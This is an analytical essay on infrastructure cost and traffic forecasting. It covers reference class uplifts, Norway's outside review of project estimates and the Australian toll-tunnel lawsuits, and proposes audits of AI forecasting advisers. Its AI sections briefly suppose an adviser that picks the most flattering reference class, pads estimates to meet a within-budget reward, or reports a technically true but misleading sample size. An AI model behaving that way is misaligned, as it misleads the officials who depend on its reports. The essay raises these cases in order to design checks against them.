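| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% → 19% | 57% → 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% → 16% | 32% → 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% → 20% | 55% → 62% |

The P50 uplift for rail has halved. With the new figures, Arup would have given Line 2 an even chance of staying within £303 million, and the promoter's £320 million would have looked slightly more likely than not to be enough. The P80 estimate would barely have moved, from £400 million to £408 million, so Arup's warning about large overruns has held up better than its warning about typical ones. The reference class has changed almost completely, and its most recent railway dates from 2011, so the lower P50 doesn't show that railway planners have improved.

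The consultants also found that as a project advances, risk shrinks mainly in the tail of the distribution rather than evenly across it. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that cuts every project's uplift to 6%.

These data show that Flyvbjerg's advice on choosing a risk level needs correcting. He recommends the P50 for funders with many projects, because savings on some will cover overruns on others, but the P50 covers only the median overrun. For the 355 railways that is 19%, while the average is 30%, so a ministry that built twenty £1 billion railways with P50 budgets should expect to end up about £2.2 billion short. The gap may be larger, because the consultants left out the top and bottom 5% of projects when they calculated the averages.

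The same report extends the method to benefits, which for railways fell a median of 30% short of the forecast. Suppose the rail link's promoter expects £2 billion of benefits at a cost of £1 billion. Applying both median corrections lowers the benefits to £1.4 billion and raises the cost to £1.19 billion, so the ratio of benefits to costs drops from 2 to about 1.2. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but an adviser who corrected only the cost would miss the shortfall in benefits, which is the larger error.

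### Does it work?

Most researchers who have tested reference class forecasting report that it improves estimates. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found generally positive results, with important exceptions. Some of the positive results came from rather easy tests.

The largest test on buildings used records of 420 completed public projects in Turkey. Bayram and Al-Jibouri compared final costs with forecasts based on the contract sums, and found that raising the forecasts by uplifts for different levels of risk brought them closer to the final costs. In a second analysis, reference class forecasting did best before the buildings had a design, but simple regression and a small neural network did better once designers had produced detailed estimates.

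The first of these results is almost automatic. If a group of projects overran by 25% on average, adding about 25% to each estimate will usually reduce the error. The test does show that Turkish overruns were regular enough for this to work. But the people who made those estimates did not know that anyone would later apply an uplift, so the test can't show how they would have behaved if they had known.

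Park examined 107 road, rail and building projects and found British estimates made with RCF more accurate than American ones made with simulation. The two countries also had different contractors, laws and accounting, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RCF. A researcher in Iceland looked at 110 transport projects there and saw no urgent need for RCF, because the Icelandic road administration's estimates were already fairly accurate.

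Themsen followed the estimates for one Danish public megaproject costing several billion kroner and concluded that RCF had not improved them. In his account, people with their own interests produced the estimate using various tools, and the same pressures affected any correction they applied. One case can't establish how often this happens, but Themsen observed how people used RCF on a live project, which the Turkish records can't show, and what he describes is a lot like what happened in Edinburgh.

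The most revealing test of RCF looks at decisions instead of forecasts. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan took 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015, and asked what would have happened if the Bank had used RCF to correct the cost estimates before approving them. The Bank would have rejected some dams that lost money, but also some that proved worth building, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better.

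For example, suppose two dams each have an estimated cost of $1 billion and will bring benefits of $1.5 billion, but one will actually cost $1.1 billion and the other $2 billion. Without a correction, the bank builds both, gaining $0.4 billion on the first and losing $0.5 billion on the second. With a 57% uplift, both estimates rise to $1.57 billion, so the bank builds neither. It avoids the loss but gives up a gain nearly as large. A uniform uplift raises every estimate in the class by the same proportion, so it can't show which dam is worth building or change any ranking by benefits per dollar.

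Reference class forecasting (RCF) is still useful for decisions. If most projects in a class lose money, making approval harder is an improvement. But a ministry can't use RCF to choose between two railways of the same type, and still needs somebody to study the details.

### How narrow should the class be?

Narrowing the class is the obvious way to tell projects apart. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam of 52 projects, in which forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more properties, but the classes also got smaller and the results less reliable. In another study, Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes on one construction project, from construction in general down to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting beat the usual methods only when the class was similar enough to the project.

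How unreliable a small class is can be worked out roughly. In a random sample of $n$ projects, a 95% confidence interval for the true P80 runs between the projects ranked about

$$0.8n\pm 1.96\sqrt{n\times 0.8\times 0.2}$$

With the 46 railways of 2004, that means from the 32nd to the 42nd. On the official curve, the 57% uplift could plausibly have been anything from 50% to 72%, or about £383 million to £438 million for Line 2. With 20 railways, the low end of the minimum Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest, the uplift could range from 47% to over 80%. With 355, the range narrows to roughly 55% to 62%, provided all 355 are really comparable.

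The 2020 data contain 18 British railways, with a P50 of 12% and a P80 of 68%, against 19% and 60% worldwide. Eighteen projects are too few to establish that the difference is real, though a British ministry might prefer its own country's record. The British P80 for bridges and tunnels is 107%, but it comes from only six projects, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

Hardie's Edinburgh Tram Inquiry recommended that the government's reference classes mention light rail specifically. His expert witnesses, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, disagreed. They had advised using statistical tests to decide which types of project to combine, and they argued that separating light railways from other railways would discard information because the two had similar overruns. Their rule is better than intuition, but such tests often miss real differences in small samples. If overruns vary as widely as in the 2002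 data, a comparison of 63 light railways with 300 others would miss a 10-point difference in their averages about half the time.

Analysts can also avoid drawing a hard boundary around the reference class. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed keeping a broad class and giving more weight to the most similar projects, with experts judging the similarity. In their experiments, this produced better forecasts than regression models. Other researchers have tried to calculate the weights from data instead of relying on experts' judgement, but somebody still has to decide which data to use to measure similarity.

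### Gaming the first estimate

Several researchers cited by Cantarelli and colleagues warn that sponsors can cancel out an expected uplift by submitting a lower figure, like the promoter who cut the rail link's estimate to £833 million. To reach the same total with a 57% uplift, the promoter would submit £637 million.

If the railway then costs £1.2 billion, the records will show an overrun of 88%. The overrun would have been 20% against an honest estimate of £1 billion. Once the ministry adds the 88% to its reference class, the uplift for the next project rises, and the next promoter has to submit an even lower figure to get approval. Honest promoters fare worst, because the ministry adds the same inflated percentage to an estimate that was already right.

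Promoters can avoid the full uplift without changing the estimate. They can choose a milder reference class, deduct something for good management, or replace the uplift with a simulation, and tie did all three. Flyvbjerg argues that planners should get a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate better than their colleagues did. By the time of the inquiry, he had never seen a case where such a reduction proved justified.

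Someone independent of the promoter could estimate the base cost from standard rates and choose the reference class before seeing what uplift it produces. Neither step stops a contractor from spending a generous budget just because it is available. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that, to prevent this, funders should make the reserve hard to draw on and have contractors share in both savings and overruns.

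### What an AI adviser could take over

Much of the work in RCF is clerical. Someone has to find old business cases, match each one to a final cost, convert the prices and decide which projects resemble the new one. An AI system could read thousands of these files and weight each project by its similarity to the rail link in length, tunnelling, ground conditions, type of contract and the promoter's experience. It would find the P80 by sorting the projects by overrun and adding up their weights until it reached 80% of the total. Cantarelli and colleagues describe an early version by Natarajan, who found that a machine learning model trained on reference class data forecast the costs of offshore oil and gas projects significantly better than RCF alone.

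Weighting doesn't escape the trade-off between broad and narrow classes, although it can hide it. A common measure of how many equally weighted projects a weighted class is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Suppose the system has 355 railways and gives 20 of them a weight of 1. If the other 335 each get a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 123 projects. If they each get 0.01, it is about 27. In both cases, the system could truthfully report that it had consulted 355 railways.

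Auditors should check the choice of reference class most closely, because it can change the forecast a lot without leaving an obvious error. Planners had access to all the uplifts below by the end of 2004, and somebody could have argued for each of them.

| Class for Line 2 | Uplift | Total on a £255m base |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, 20% risk | 32% | £337m |
| Standard civil engineering, upper limit | 44% | £367m |
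| Rail, 20% risk | 57% | £400m |
| Non-standard civil engineering, upper limit | 66% | £423m |

An AI adviser can produce such a table for every project at almost no cost, and officials should ask for it. They should also require the system to set its criteria for similarity before it sees any overruns, and to record every class it tries. Otherwise it could search hundreds of defensible classes for the one its user would like best, far faster than tie's staff could have. Even when given the right class, a language model may not give its figures enough weight.

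Auditors can test the system's choice of class now, without waiting for the rail link's final cost. They can take many completed transport projects, such as railways, withhold the final costs, and have the system choose a class and set a P80 for each. About 80% of the projects should come in at or below their P80. But a system that put all transport projects into one class could pass this test overall while setting road budgets too high and rail budgets too low. Auditors therefore need to check the percentage separately for each kind of project.

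They can also score each P80 with a penalty of 80p for every pound the actual cost is above it and 20p for every pound the cost is below it. The true P80 gives the lowest penalty on average. If the rail link costs £1.3 billion, a P80 of £1.57 billion incurs a penalty of £54 million, and a P80 of £1.2 billion incurs one of £80 million. A system that always recommends enormous reserves would score badly, even though its projects would almost never overrun.

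Promoters write the documents from which the system would judge similarity, and once they know how it works, they can tailor those documents to it. Tests on old projects can't detect this further weakness. Building a tram line through a city centre means digging up and relaying many streets, so a promoter could describe it, accurately enough, in terms that resemble a road scheme. Auditors could give the system a second description of the same project, written by an opponent, and see whether the uplift changes.

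## Norway's outside review of project estimates before approval

In Norway, outside consultants redo the risk analysis of most large state projects before parliament votes on the money. They use much the same technique as tie, the Edinburgh tram's promoter, which was able to replace the official correction with a risk analysis by its own staff. The budgets the consultants have checked have been fairly accurate, but the earlier figures, which ministers used to choose the projects, have been much less so.

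### Who reviews what

Norway started the scheme in 2000, after two decades of scandals over public projects. A government working group had found 8 of 11 projects over budget (Odeck, Welde and Volden, *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, 2015). The finance ministry's current rules, *Statens prosjektmodell* (Finansdepartementet, 2025), cover state projects likely to cost more than NOK 1 billion (somewhat under €100 million), or NOK 300 million for digital projects. Closely related measures count together, which makes it harder to avoid review by splitting a project up. The rules exempt the state's oil and gas investments, the regional health authorities and the electricity grid company. The state railway company and one of the state's road builders arrange their own reviews of final estimates.

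Seven consortia hold framework agreements to carry out the reviews. Most of their members are consulting and engineering firms, according to *The quality assurance scheme*, a description by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The ministry responsible for a project buys the review from one of the seven, in cooperation with the finance ministry. The reviewers therefore answer jointly to the finance ministry and the ministry that wants the project. Firms that have already worked on a project can't review it.

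The first review, added in 2005, comes before the cabinet chooses what kind of project to pursue. The responsible ministry has to compare doing nothing with at least two different solutions, and give a P50 and a P85 for the cost of each. For the rail link, somebody would have raised buses as an alternative at this stage. The reviewers check whether the options fit the problem, do their own uncertainty and cost-benefit analyses, and rank the options.

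The second review comes after planners have worked out the chosen project in detail, and usually takes two to five months. The reviewers examine the full cost estimate, at least two possible contract strategies, and a record of what has changed since the first review. They then assess the project's components and risks to make their own estimate of how uncertain the total cost is. Groom and Armendariz (2021), in *Managing Megaprojects*, note that the scheme does not explicitly provide for reference class forecasting.

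Norway uses the reviewers' figures to set two budgets. Parliament normally sets a ceiling at the P85, minus the value of cuts that the project could make if money ran short. The agency building the project gets only the P50. Suppose the reviewers put the rail link's P50 at £1.2 billion and its P85 at £1.5 billion, and identify £50 million of possible cuts. Parliament would approve £1.45 billion, but the agency would have to plan to spend £1.2 billion and would need its ministry's consent to use any of the remaining £250 million. Odeck and colleagues explain that the lower figure is meant to discourage agencies from spending the reserve.

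### How the checked budgets turned out

Concept, a research programme at the same university, has followed more than 300 projects since 2000. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) reports that about 25% of 96 reviewed projects exceeded their budgets. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) gives more detail for 94 projects.

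| | Share expected below it | Actual share below it | Average final cost relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's budget (P50) | 50% | 41% | 4.4% above |
| Parliament's ceiling (about P85) | 85% | 74% | 4.8% below |

Costs averaged 4.4% above the P50, which is a good result compared with the 28% overrun in the dataset of 258 transport projects, although a P50 already includes an allowance for risk and many of those older estimates presumably did not. The P50s could also be correct despite this average, because a few very large overruns can raise the average above the median.

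However, the ceilings look too low. If they had been true P85s, about 80 of the 94 projects would have finished below them, but only about 70 did. If the errors were independent, a shortfall that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Some of the gap arises because the list of cuts puts the ceiling slightly below the P85, but the reviewers have probably also underestimated how badly a project can go. Groom and Armendariz report that 17 of an earlier 78 projects exceeded their P85 and consider this consistent with the definition of a P85, but that definition implies about 12.

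How much of the improvement is due to the reviews is harder to establish. The study in which 8 of 11 projects went over budget is a favourable baseline for the reviews, because the government commissioned it in response to scandals. Odeck's study of 620 mostly small road projects from 1992 to 1995 found that about half went over budget and that the average overrun was 7.9%. The road authority had also begun using probabilities in its estimates in the mid-1990s, was under pressure from the national auditor, and later reorganised.

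Odeck and colleagues compared road projects from before and after the scheme began and found a statistically significant fall in overruns. But the road authorities' own estimates had become systematically too high, not more accurate, and the outside consultants' estimates were closer to the final costs. Officials who expect blame for overruns but not for padded estimates have a reason to estimate high. An AI adviser rewarded for the share of projects that stay within budget would have the same incentive.

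(Researchers connected with Concept wrote most of these studies, and the finance ministry, which runs the scheme, also funds the programme. They do publish unwelcome findings, including most of those below.)

### The growth before the check

All these results measure costs from the second review onwards. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold's (2025) report on cost control in early planning, *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, summarises an older study of Norwegian roads that measured how much costs grew from three different starting points to the final cost.

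| Starting point | Projects | Average growth to final cost |
|---|---|---|
| First mention in parliament | 15 | 53% |
| Priority in the national transport plan | 21 | 38% |
| Agency's approved budget | 31 | 1% |

Almost all the growth came before the budget was approved, but the three samples differ, so subtracting one figure from another gives only a rough estimate. In a related analysis, Welde, Odeck and Saxebol put the average increase before approval at 30–50% and called the overrun during construction negligible. They concluded that quality assurance should concentrate on the early estimates.

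Norway already had a review at that stage, partly to control early costs. Most of the roads in the older study had never gone through it. But among 27 later projects that went through both reviews, estimates still rose by an average of 43% in constant prices between the first and the second. The national auditor found an increase of nearly 43%, or more than NOK 63 billion, on a group of intercity railways. So outside review alone didn't make the early figures reliable.

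A likely reason the early estimates were unrealistic is that nobody had to keep within them. The second review, by contrast, produces a budget, and an agency that exceeds it has to ask for more money. Welde and colleagues' interviewees said that realistic early estimates had seemed less important because officials would use them only to compare options. Some also said that specialists estimated their own parts of a project in isolation, so nobody accounted for the complexity of the whole.

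Using rough figures to compare projects is defensible if they are all wrong by about the same proportion. Suppose the cabinet is choosing between the rail link, with an estimated cost of £0.7 billion and benefits of £1.3 billion, and a bus network costing £0.6 billion with benefits of £1.1 billion. The railway has the higher net benefit, £0.6 billion against £0.5 billion. If both costs then rise by 43%, the railway is still slightly better. But if the railway's cost rises to £1 billion while the buses cost what the planners expected, the railway's net benefit falls to £0.3 billion and the cabinet has chosen the worse option.

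The second review might not reveal this mistake. The reviewers could correctly estimate the railway's cost at £1 billion, parliament could approve it, and the agency could build it for that amount. The project would then have no recorded overrun, even though the buses should have been chosen instead. In *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, Welde raises this possibility for Norwegian roads, asking whether false information at the early stages leads to the wrong concepts being chosen.

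Low early estimates also favour building something over building nothing. Groom and Armendariz report that, of 65 projects that had gone to the first review by March 2015, the government rejected 6% in favour of doing nothing. Another 15% went back for more work, stalled or were withdrawn. If costs typically rose later by 43%, some of the projects that continued probably looked worthwhile only because the estimates were too low. The second review can still stop them, but by then a ministry has spent years planning one solution and has dropped the others.

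### Fixing the earlier figure

In 2017 the government added a cost target for the planning phase. Planners have to design towards it and log every change in scope or cost, with the reason and the name of whoever decided it. Welde and colleagues examined 20 projects planned under this system. At the end of planning, the projects' cost estimates were on average 3% above the target, ranging from 16% below to 38% above.

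This is less of an improvement on 43% than it appears, because the target usually came later than the first review. For 14 of the projects, the researchers also found an estimate from before the planning phase. Costs for those projects had already grown by 29% when the target was set, and hardly changed afterwards. When Norway began checking the final budget, the remaining growth was in the years before it. There is now a target for those years, but much of the growth happens before it is set.

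The 3% figure may also be too favourable. The sample left out projects whose goals, scope or concept had changed substantially, the projects most likely to miss a target. The researchers acknowledge that the agencies also helped choose the projects.

Planners can also meet a target by removing parts of the project. In an earlier group of 12 projects, estimates fell by an average of 3% between the two reviews, but several projects had shrunk. If planners keep the rail link at £1.2 billion by dropping two stations, they meet the target, but passengers may be worse off. Welde and colleagues had no data on benefits, so they could not tell how often such cuts did harm. Elsewhere, cost targets have also failed to contain costs. Among 63 large American defence purchases, cost growth was 19 percentage points higher in those designed to a cost target than in those managed conventionally.

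Under the 2025 rules, the cabinet normally sets the target when it chooses the concept or early in the planning phase. If it sets the target when it chooses the concept, the estimate can't grow unnoticed between the two decisions. But road projects still get their targets only after a municipal plan, and public buildings only after a separate phase in which officials define the project more closely.

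### Getting a second estimate from an AI system

The Norwegian reviewers are independent of the agency proposing a project in two ways. They don't work for the agency, so they have less reason to slant the figures. They are also different people with experience of different projects, so they won't necessarily make the same mistakes. A finance ministry could easily reproduce the first kind of independence by instructing a second AI system to check the first one's estimate. The second kind is harder to reproduce, because two AI systems trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, whoever instructs them.

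Suppose the errors of each system have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and a correlation of $\rho$ with the errors of the other. The standard deviations for the average of the two estimates and for the gap between them are

$$40\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 40\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

| Correlation | Error of the average (points) | Gap between the two (points) |
|---|---|---|
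| 0 | 28 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 18 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the two systems' estimates are usually quite close, which officials would find reassuring, but averaging them is hardly better than using one. Averaging also does nothing to reduce a bias that both systems share. If both systems' estimates are 20% too low on average, the combined estimates will be too.

Auditors can measure the correlation between the two systems' errors by having both estimate the same completed projects without seeing the final costs. If it is high, changing the method will probably help more than adding another model. One system could add up component costs while the other uses reference class forecasting, or a human could make one of the two estimates. The second estimator should commit to a figure before seeing the first estimate. Norwegian reviewers start from the agency's documents, including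 its estimate, and may stay too close to it.

The Norwegian consultants also have to compete for their agreements. The current ones date from September 2023 and run for two years, with an option for two more, according to NTNU's *Dagens ordning*. A ministry can also replace the supplier of an AI reviewer, but this achieves little if the replacement has learned the same errors.

An AI reviewer's main advantage may be that it can review projects earlier and more often. It could estimate every option before the cabinet chooses, including the buses, and check projects too small for the Norwegian scheme. Odeck and colleagues recommend similar reviews for smaller projects, where overruns have been very large.

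The adviser could also state the cost at which its recommendation would change. In the example above, the railway is better than the buses only if it costs less than £0.8 billion. Finansdepartementet already tells ministries to reconsider the chosen concept if its scope, costs or benefits change considerably, but doesn't say how large a change counts. If the adviser had recorded the £0.8 billion threshold, officials would know to reopen the comparison as soon as the estimate passed it, while they could still choose the buses.

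This depends on keeping good records. Researchers could find the early growth in estimates only because Norwegian projects have to send both reviews and their main planning documents to Concept. The change logs are less complete, and often lack the date of a change, its cost or the person who decided it. Software could fill in those fields automatically, and store the version of the AI system and the documents it read, so that an auditor could ask the system the same question again. Even with the documents, Welde and colleagues often could not find the original estimate for the part of a concept that later became a project. The record has to start with the figures the cabinet saw when it chose a concept, in enough detail for someone to find the estimate for one part, such as the rail link, ten years later.

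## Australian toll roads and the liability of traffic forecasters

The consultants who forecast traffic for the Clem7, a toll tunnel that bypasses Brisbane's city centre, worked for a consortium bidding to build it, whereas Norway's outside reviewers have little to gain if a project goes ahead. The tunnel opened in 2010 and attracted about a quarter of the forecast traffic. Its owner collapsed, and investors, receivers and a bank sued the forecasters and recovered hundreds of millions of dollars, but no court ruled on whether the forecast had been reasonable.

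### The forecast and the traffic

RiverCity Motorway, the consortium's company, offered shares to the public in June 2006. It raised about A$700 million from investors and borrowed another A$1.4 billion, according to a filing by AECOM, an American engineering group. AECOM's Australian subsidiary forecast 60,451 trips a day one month after opening and 100,284 after 18 months, *Tunnels and Tunnelling* reported. *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (Harvey, 2011) compared the forecast with the first year's traffic.

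| Months after opening | Forecast trips a day | Actual trips a day | Actual as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 21,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 23,000 | 29% |
| 6 | 91,000 | 28,000 | 31% |
| 9 | 94,000 | 24,000 | 26% |
| 12 | 95,000 | 26,000 | 27% |

The comparison flatters the forecast, because the tolls were lower than AECOM had assumed.

RiverCity went into administration in February 2011. Queensland Motorways bought the Clem7 tunnel in 2013 for A$618 million, about a fifth of the A$3 billion it had cost, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*. New toll roads often take a few years to build up traffic, but the specialist blog Road Pricing (2016) put the Clem7's traffic at 27,000 vehicles a day, almost the same as at the end of its first year.

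### Twenty plausible assumptions

AECOM modelled the morning peak and multiplied the result by an "expansion factor" to get a daily total. For a modelled peak of 8,000 vehicles, a factor of 8 gives 64,000 a day and a factor of 10 gives 80,000. Participants at BITRE's *Patronage Forecasting Symposium* (2011), held by the Australian government's transport research bureau, called these factors critical. According to BITRE, they also complained that forecasters often take population and employment projections from third parties, and that these projections can be somewhat arbitrary.

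The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2015) sets out the investors' main allegations. The investors said that AECOM's earlier forecasts for Brisbane City Council, which used a model of the whole day, were about 50% lower, and that up to A$1 million of its A$2.5 million fee depended on the consortium winning the contract. AECOM had also prepared a more cautious forecast for the banks, but the summary in the share offer left it out.

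Some of AECOM's own staff apparently had doubts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016) quotes a November 2005 email from one of them asking colleagues to tell the consortium that the cautious forecast was "the most realistic scenario". In July 2006, when the share offer was still open or had just closed, another wrote that the forecast rested on perhaps 20 key assumptions. He had seen each one "pushed to the most favourable position for the revenue", though still within the plausible range, and thought it unlikely that they would all turn out that way. AECOM denied believing that its forecast was unlikely to come true, and the writer of the second email said the same in a statement. The judge thought that email might be open to more than one interpretation.

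Whatever he meant by it, the email describes a way of producing an enormous error out of small ones. If 20 assumptions each raise a forecast by 6.7%, and their effects multiply, the result is

$$1.067^{20}\approx 3.66$$

times too high. The forecast for the Clem7's twelfth month was 3.65 times the actual traffic. An official who checked the assumptions one at a time could have found every one of them plausible. Even if each had a 50% chance of turning out as favourably as assumed, the chance that all 20 would do so is about one in a million if they are independent. (They aren't, since population and employment tend to rise together, but the chance would still be small.)

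An AI adviser's forecasts can go wrong in the same way, but officials can test for this as soon as they receive a forecast. They can have the system rerun its model with every assumption set to the middle of its plausible range. If the forecast falls by half, the original assumptions mostly pushed it upward.

### Are all traffic forecasts this bad?

Most traffic forecasts are much more accurate than those for the Australian toll roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) has the best-known dataset. It compares forecast demand with actual demand, as their 2002 paper did for costs. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) gives the results for 208 projects in 14 countries. On average, railways carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, and roads carried 9.5% more vehicles. Half of the road forecasts were still wrong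 by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high.

*Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (NCHRP Report 934, 2020), a larger study for American highway agencies, covers nearly 1,300 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the average error, ignoring direction, was 17%.

Toll roads tend to carry less traffic than forecast. BITRE summarises work by Robert Bain and colleagues at the rating agency Standard & Poor's, who found that traffic on 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels was 23% below forecast in the first year and had hardly caught up by the fifth. Slides published by BITRE also cite an older JP Morgan study of 14 American toll roads, only one of which exceeded its forecast.

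| Sample | Projects | Average traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Railways (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | 25 | 51% below |
| Roads, about 90% toll-free (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | 183 | 9.5% above |
| Roads (NCHRP Report 934) | about 1,300 | 6% below |
| Toll roads, bridges and tunnels (Standard & Poor's) | 104 | 23% below |
| Australian toll roads (Li and Hensher) | 5 | 45% below |

With only five roads, BITRE could not tell whether Australian forecasts were really worse than the world average. But the Clem7 was extreme even among Standard & Poor's toll roads. Its traffic after a year was 0.27 times the forecast, nearly two standard deviations below the average of 0.77 for those roads.

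Traffic on toll roads is harder to forecast than traffic on free roads, which explains part of the gap between them. A planner who widens a free road can start by counting the cars already on it, but a new toll tunnel has no existing traffic, and the forecaster has to predict how many drivers will think the time saved is worth the toll. Harvey points out that models usually assign a single value of time to all drivers on the same kind of trip, although these values vary widely and the people who pay tolls come from the top of the range. This can make a model overestimate how many drivers will choose the toll road.

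Ordinary error would make forecasts too low as well as too high, but forecasts for toll roads are mostly too high. Highway agencies mainly use forecasts to decide how large a free road should be, whereas a company bidding for a toll road needs one to show how it will repay its investors. TransportXtra's *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts* lists high construction costs and fixed tolls among the pressures towards optimism, because they leave a high traffic forecast as the only way to make the project pay.

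The studies also drew their projects from different sources. Report 934 relied largely on highway agencies' routine files, while Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, was interested in roads that had to earn money. An AI adviser forecasting traffic on the Clem7 from all 1,300 projects in Report 934 would have had much more data than one using the 104 toll facilities, but it would have corrected the forecast far too little.

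### The highest of four honest forecasts

Forecasts for toll roads can be too high even if nobody deliberately inflates them. Suppose 50,000 vehicles a day will use a proposed road, and four companies bid for it. Each has an honest forecaster who is right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20%. (That spread is realistic even for free roads. If errors follow a bell curve, the average miss of 17% in Report 934 implies a standard deviation of about 21%.) The company with the highest forecast expects the most revenue, so it can offer the government the best price and wins.

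The largest of four independent draws from a standard bell curve is 1.03 on average, so the winning forecast is too high by

$$1.03\times 20\%\approx 21\%$$

or about 60,300 vehicles a day. There is a 94% chance that it is above the true figure, because it falls below only if all four forecasts do, and $1-0.5^4\approx 0.94$. Once the road opens, traffic will be about a sixth below the winning forecast. That is a good part of the 23% shortfall that Standard & Poor's found.

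This is the winner's curse, which also made the cheapest-looking railways overrun. The effect is weaker in practice because real bids differ in more than their traffic forecasts. Any error that the bidders share, such as one from using the same government population projection, also weakens it, because the error raises all four forecasts together and doesn't affect who wins. An experienced bidder can allow for the curse by lowering its forecast, but a forecaster whose fee depends on winning has little reason to suggest this.

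Selection can't explain the Clem7 forecast, which was about 265% too high. But it matters when deciding whom to blame, because a government that penalised every winning forecaster whose road's traffic fell a sixth short of the forecast would mostly be punishing them for having won. Harvey recommends that forecasters share financial responsibility, and such a contract would have to allow for the expected shortfall. The government can also avoid the problem by averaging the four forecasts. The average is unbiased if the forecasters are, and its standard deviation is only 10%.

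### The most attractive of several AI answers

Language models usually give a somewhat different answer each time, so a promoter can now get a choice of forecasts without hiring rival consultants. Suppose the rail link will actually bring benefits of £2 billion, and the promoter asks four AI systems for a forecast and puts the highest in the business case. If the systems' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20%, that figure will be £2.41 billion on average.

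Asking one system four times has a smaller effect, because its answers share most of their errors. If $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors, the average excess is

$$\sigma\, m_n\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Answers compared | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 21% | 7% |
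| 10 | 31% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 16% |

A hundred answers from one system would cost a promoter very little and still add 16%. Asking repeatedly also wouldn't remove the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 19% here.

Software can make the same selection without anyone intending it. Some systems generate several answers and show the user only the one that a second model scores highest. If those scores correlate with the forecasts' optimism at $r$, and the errors are independent, the bias is $r\,\sigma\,m_n$. With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 answers, the forecast shown is 25% too high.

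Officials can remove most of this selection bias by using the average or median of all the answers, if they receive all of them. A promoter who submits only one answer can truthfully say that an AI system produced it, even if the promoter picked it from many. The ministry therefore needs either to run the system itself or to require a log of every question and answer. The log should include the questions because a promoter can also reword a question until the forecast becomes more favourable.

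### Ten years to a settlement

RiverCity's receivers sued AECOM's Australian subsidiary on 14 May 2012, and a bank sued four days later. The investors' class action began on 31 May, three weeks before the sixth anniversary of the offer document. Australian law generally gives claimants six years to sue after their claim arises, and this deadline probably influenced the timing.

AECOM settled with the receivers and the bank for US$205 million in July 2015. The investors settled for A$121 million the following year, less than four months before a three-month trial was due to start. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), there were 696 investors, and their legal costs were A$19.2 million. Their lawyers, Maurice Blackburn, made the final payments in November 2016, more than ten years after the offer. The tunnel's failure was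 obvious within months of its opening, so most of the delay after that came from the legal process.

It is hard to tell how much this cost the forecasters. AECOM reported that the US$205 million had no material impact on its results. Its Australian subsidiary told the court that the settlement had not harmed its finances, and the judge suggested that the parent company or an insurer might have paid. The terms of the A$121 million settlement are confidential apart from the total, so AECOM's share isn't publicly known. According to InfraPPP World's sources, AECOM decided to stop forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads. That would have been a real consequence, though it didn't change the bidding system that had rewarded high forecasts.

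Brisbane's next toll tunnel, the Airport Link, also fell far short of its traffic forecast. The forecast was 135,000 vehicles a day, but after a free period the tunnel carried 53,172 at a discounted toll, according to press reports quoted by Greater Auckland's *Another Australian PPP fails will we learn from it* (2012). Arup's Australian arm made the forecast for clients who were bidding for the road. Another Arup office had doubted the promoter's figures for Edinburgh's tram when it checked them for a parliamentary committee. Two jobs by different offices don't prove much, but the contrast is what one would expect if forecasts depend more on the client than on the firm.

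The receivers claimed about A$2.2 billion. They began their case in May 2014, and by the time it reached a hearing in October 2017, their main expert report ran to 998 pages, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *BrisConnections Finance Pty Limited (Receivers and Managers Appointed) v Arup Pty Limited* (2017). The most damaging evidence came from Arup's former lead forecaster, who agreed under cross-examination that the model had treated the toll route as cheaper because drivers paid electronically, and that this was "totally and utterly absurd". Arup then settled for a reported sum of more than A$100 million, according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit*. An independent reviewer with access to the model could have found the error before anyone dug the tunnel.

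### When the harm comes after the deadline

Both tunnels failed quickly, and their private investors and lenders had money to recover. A failure of the rail link would take longer to show, and the link has no private investors or lenders in that position. If it attracts only half the forecast passengers, taxpayers will bear the losses. They can't sue the forecaster themselves, so any claim would have to come from the ministry that took the advice.

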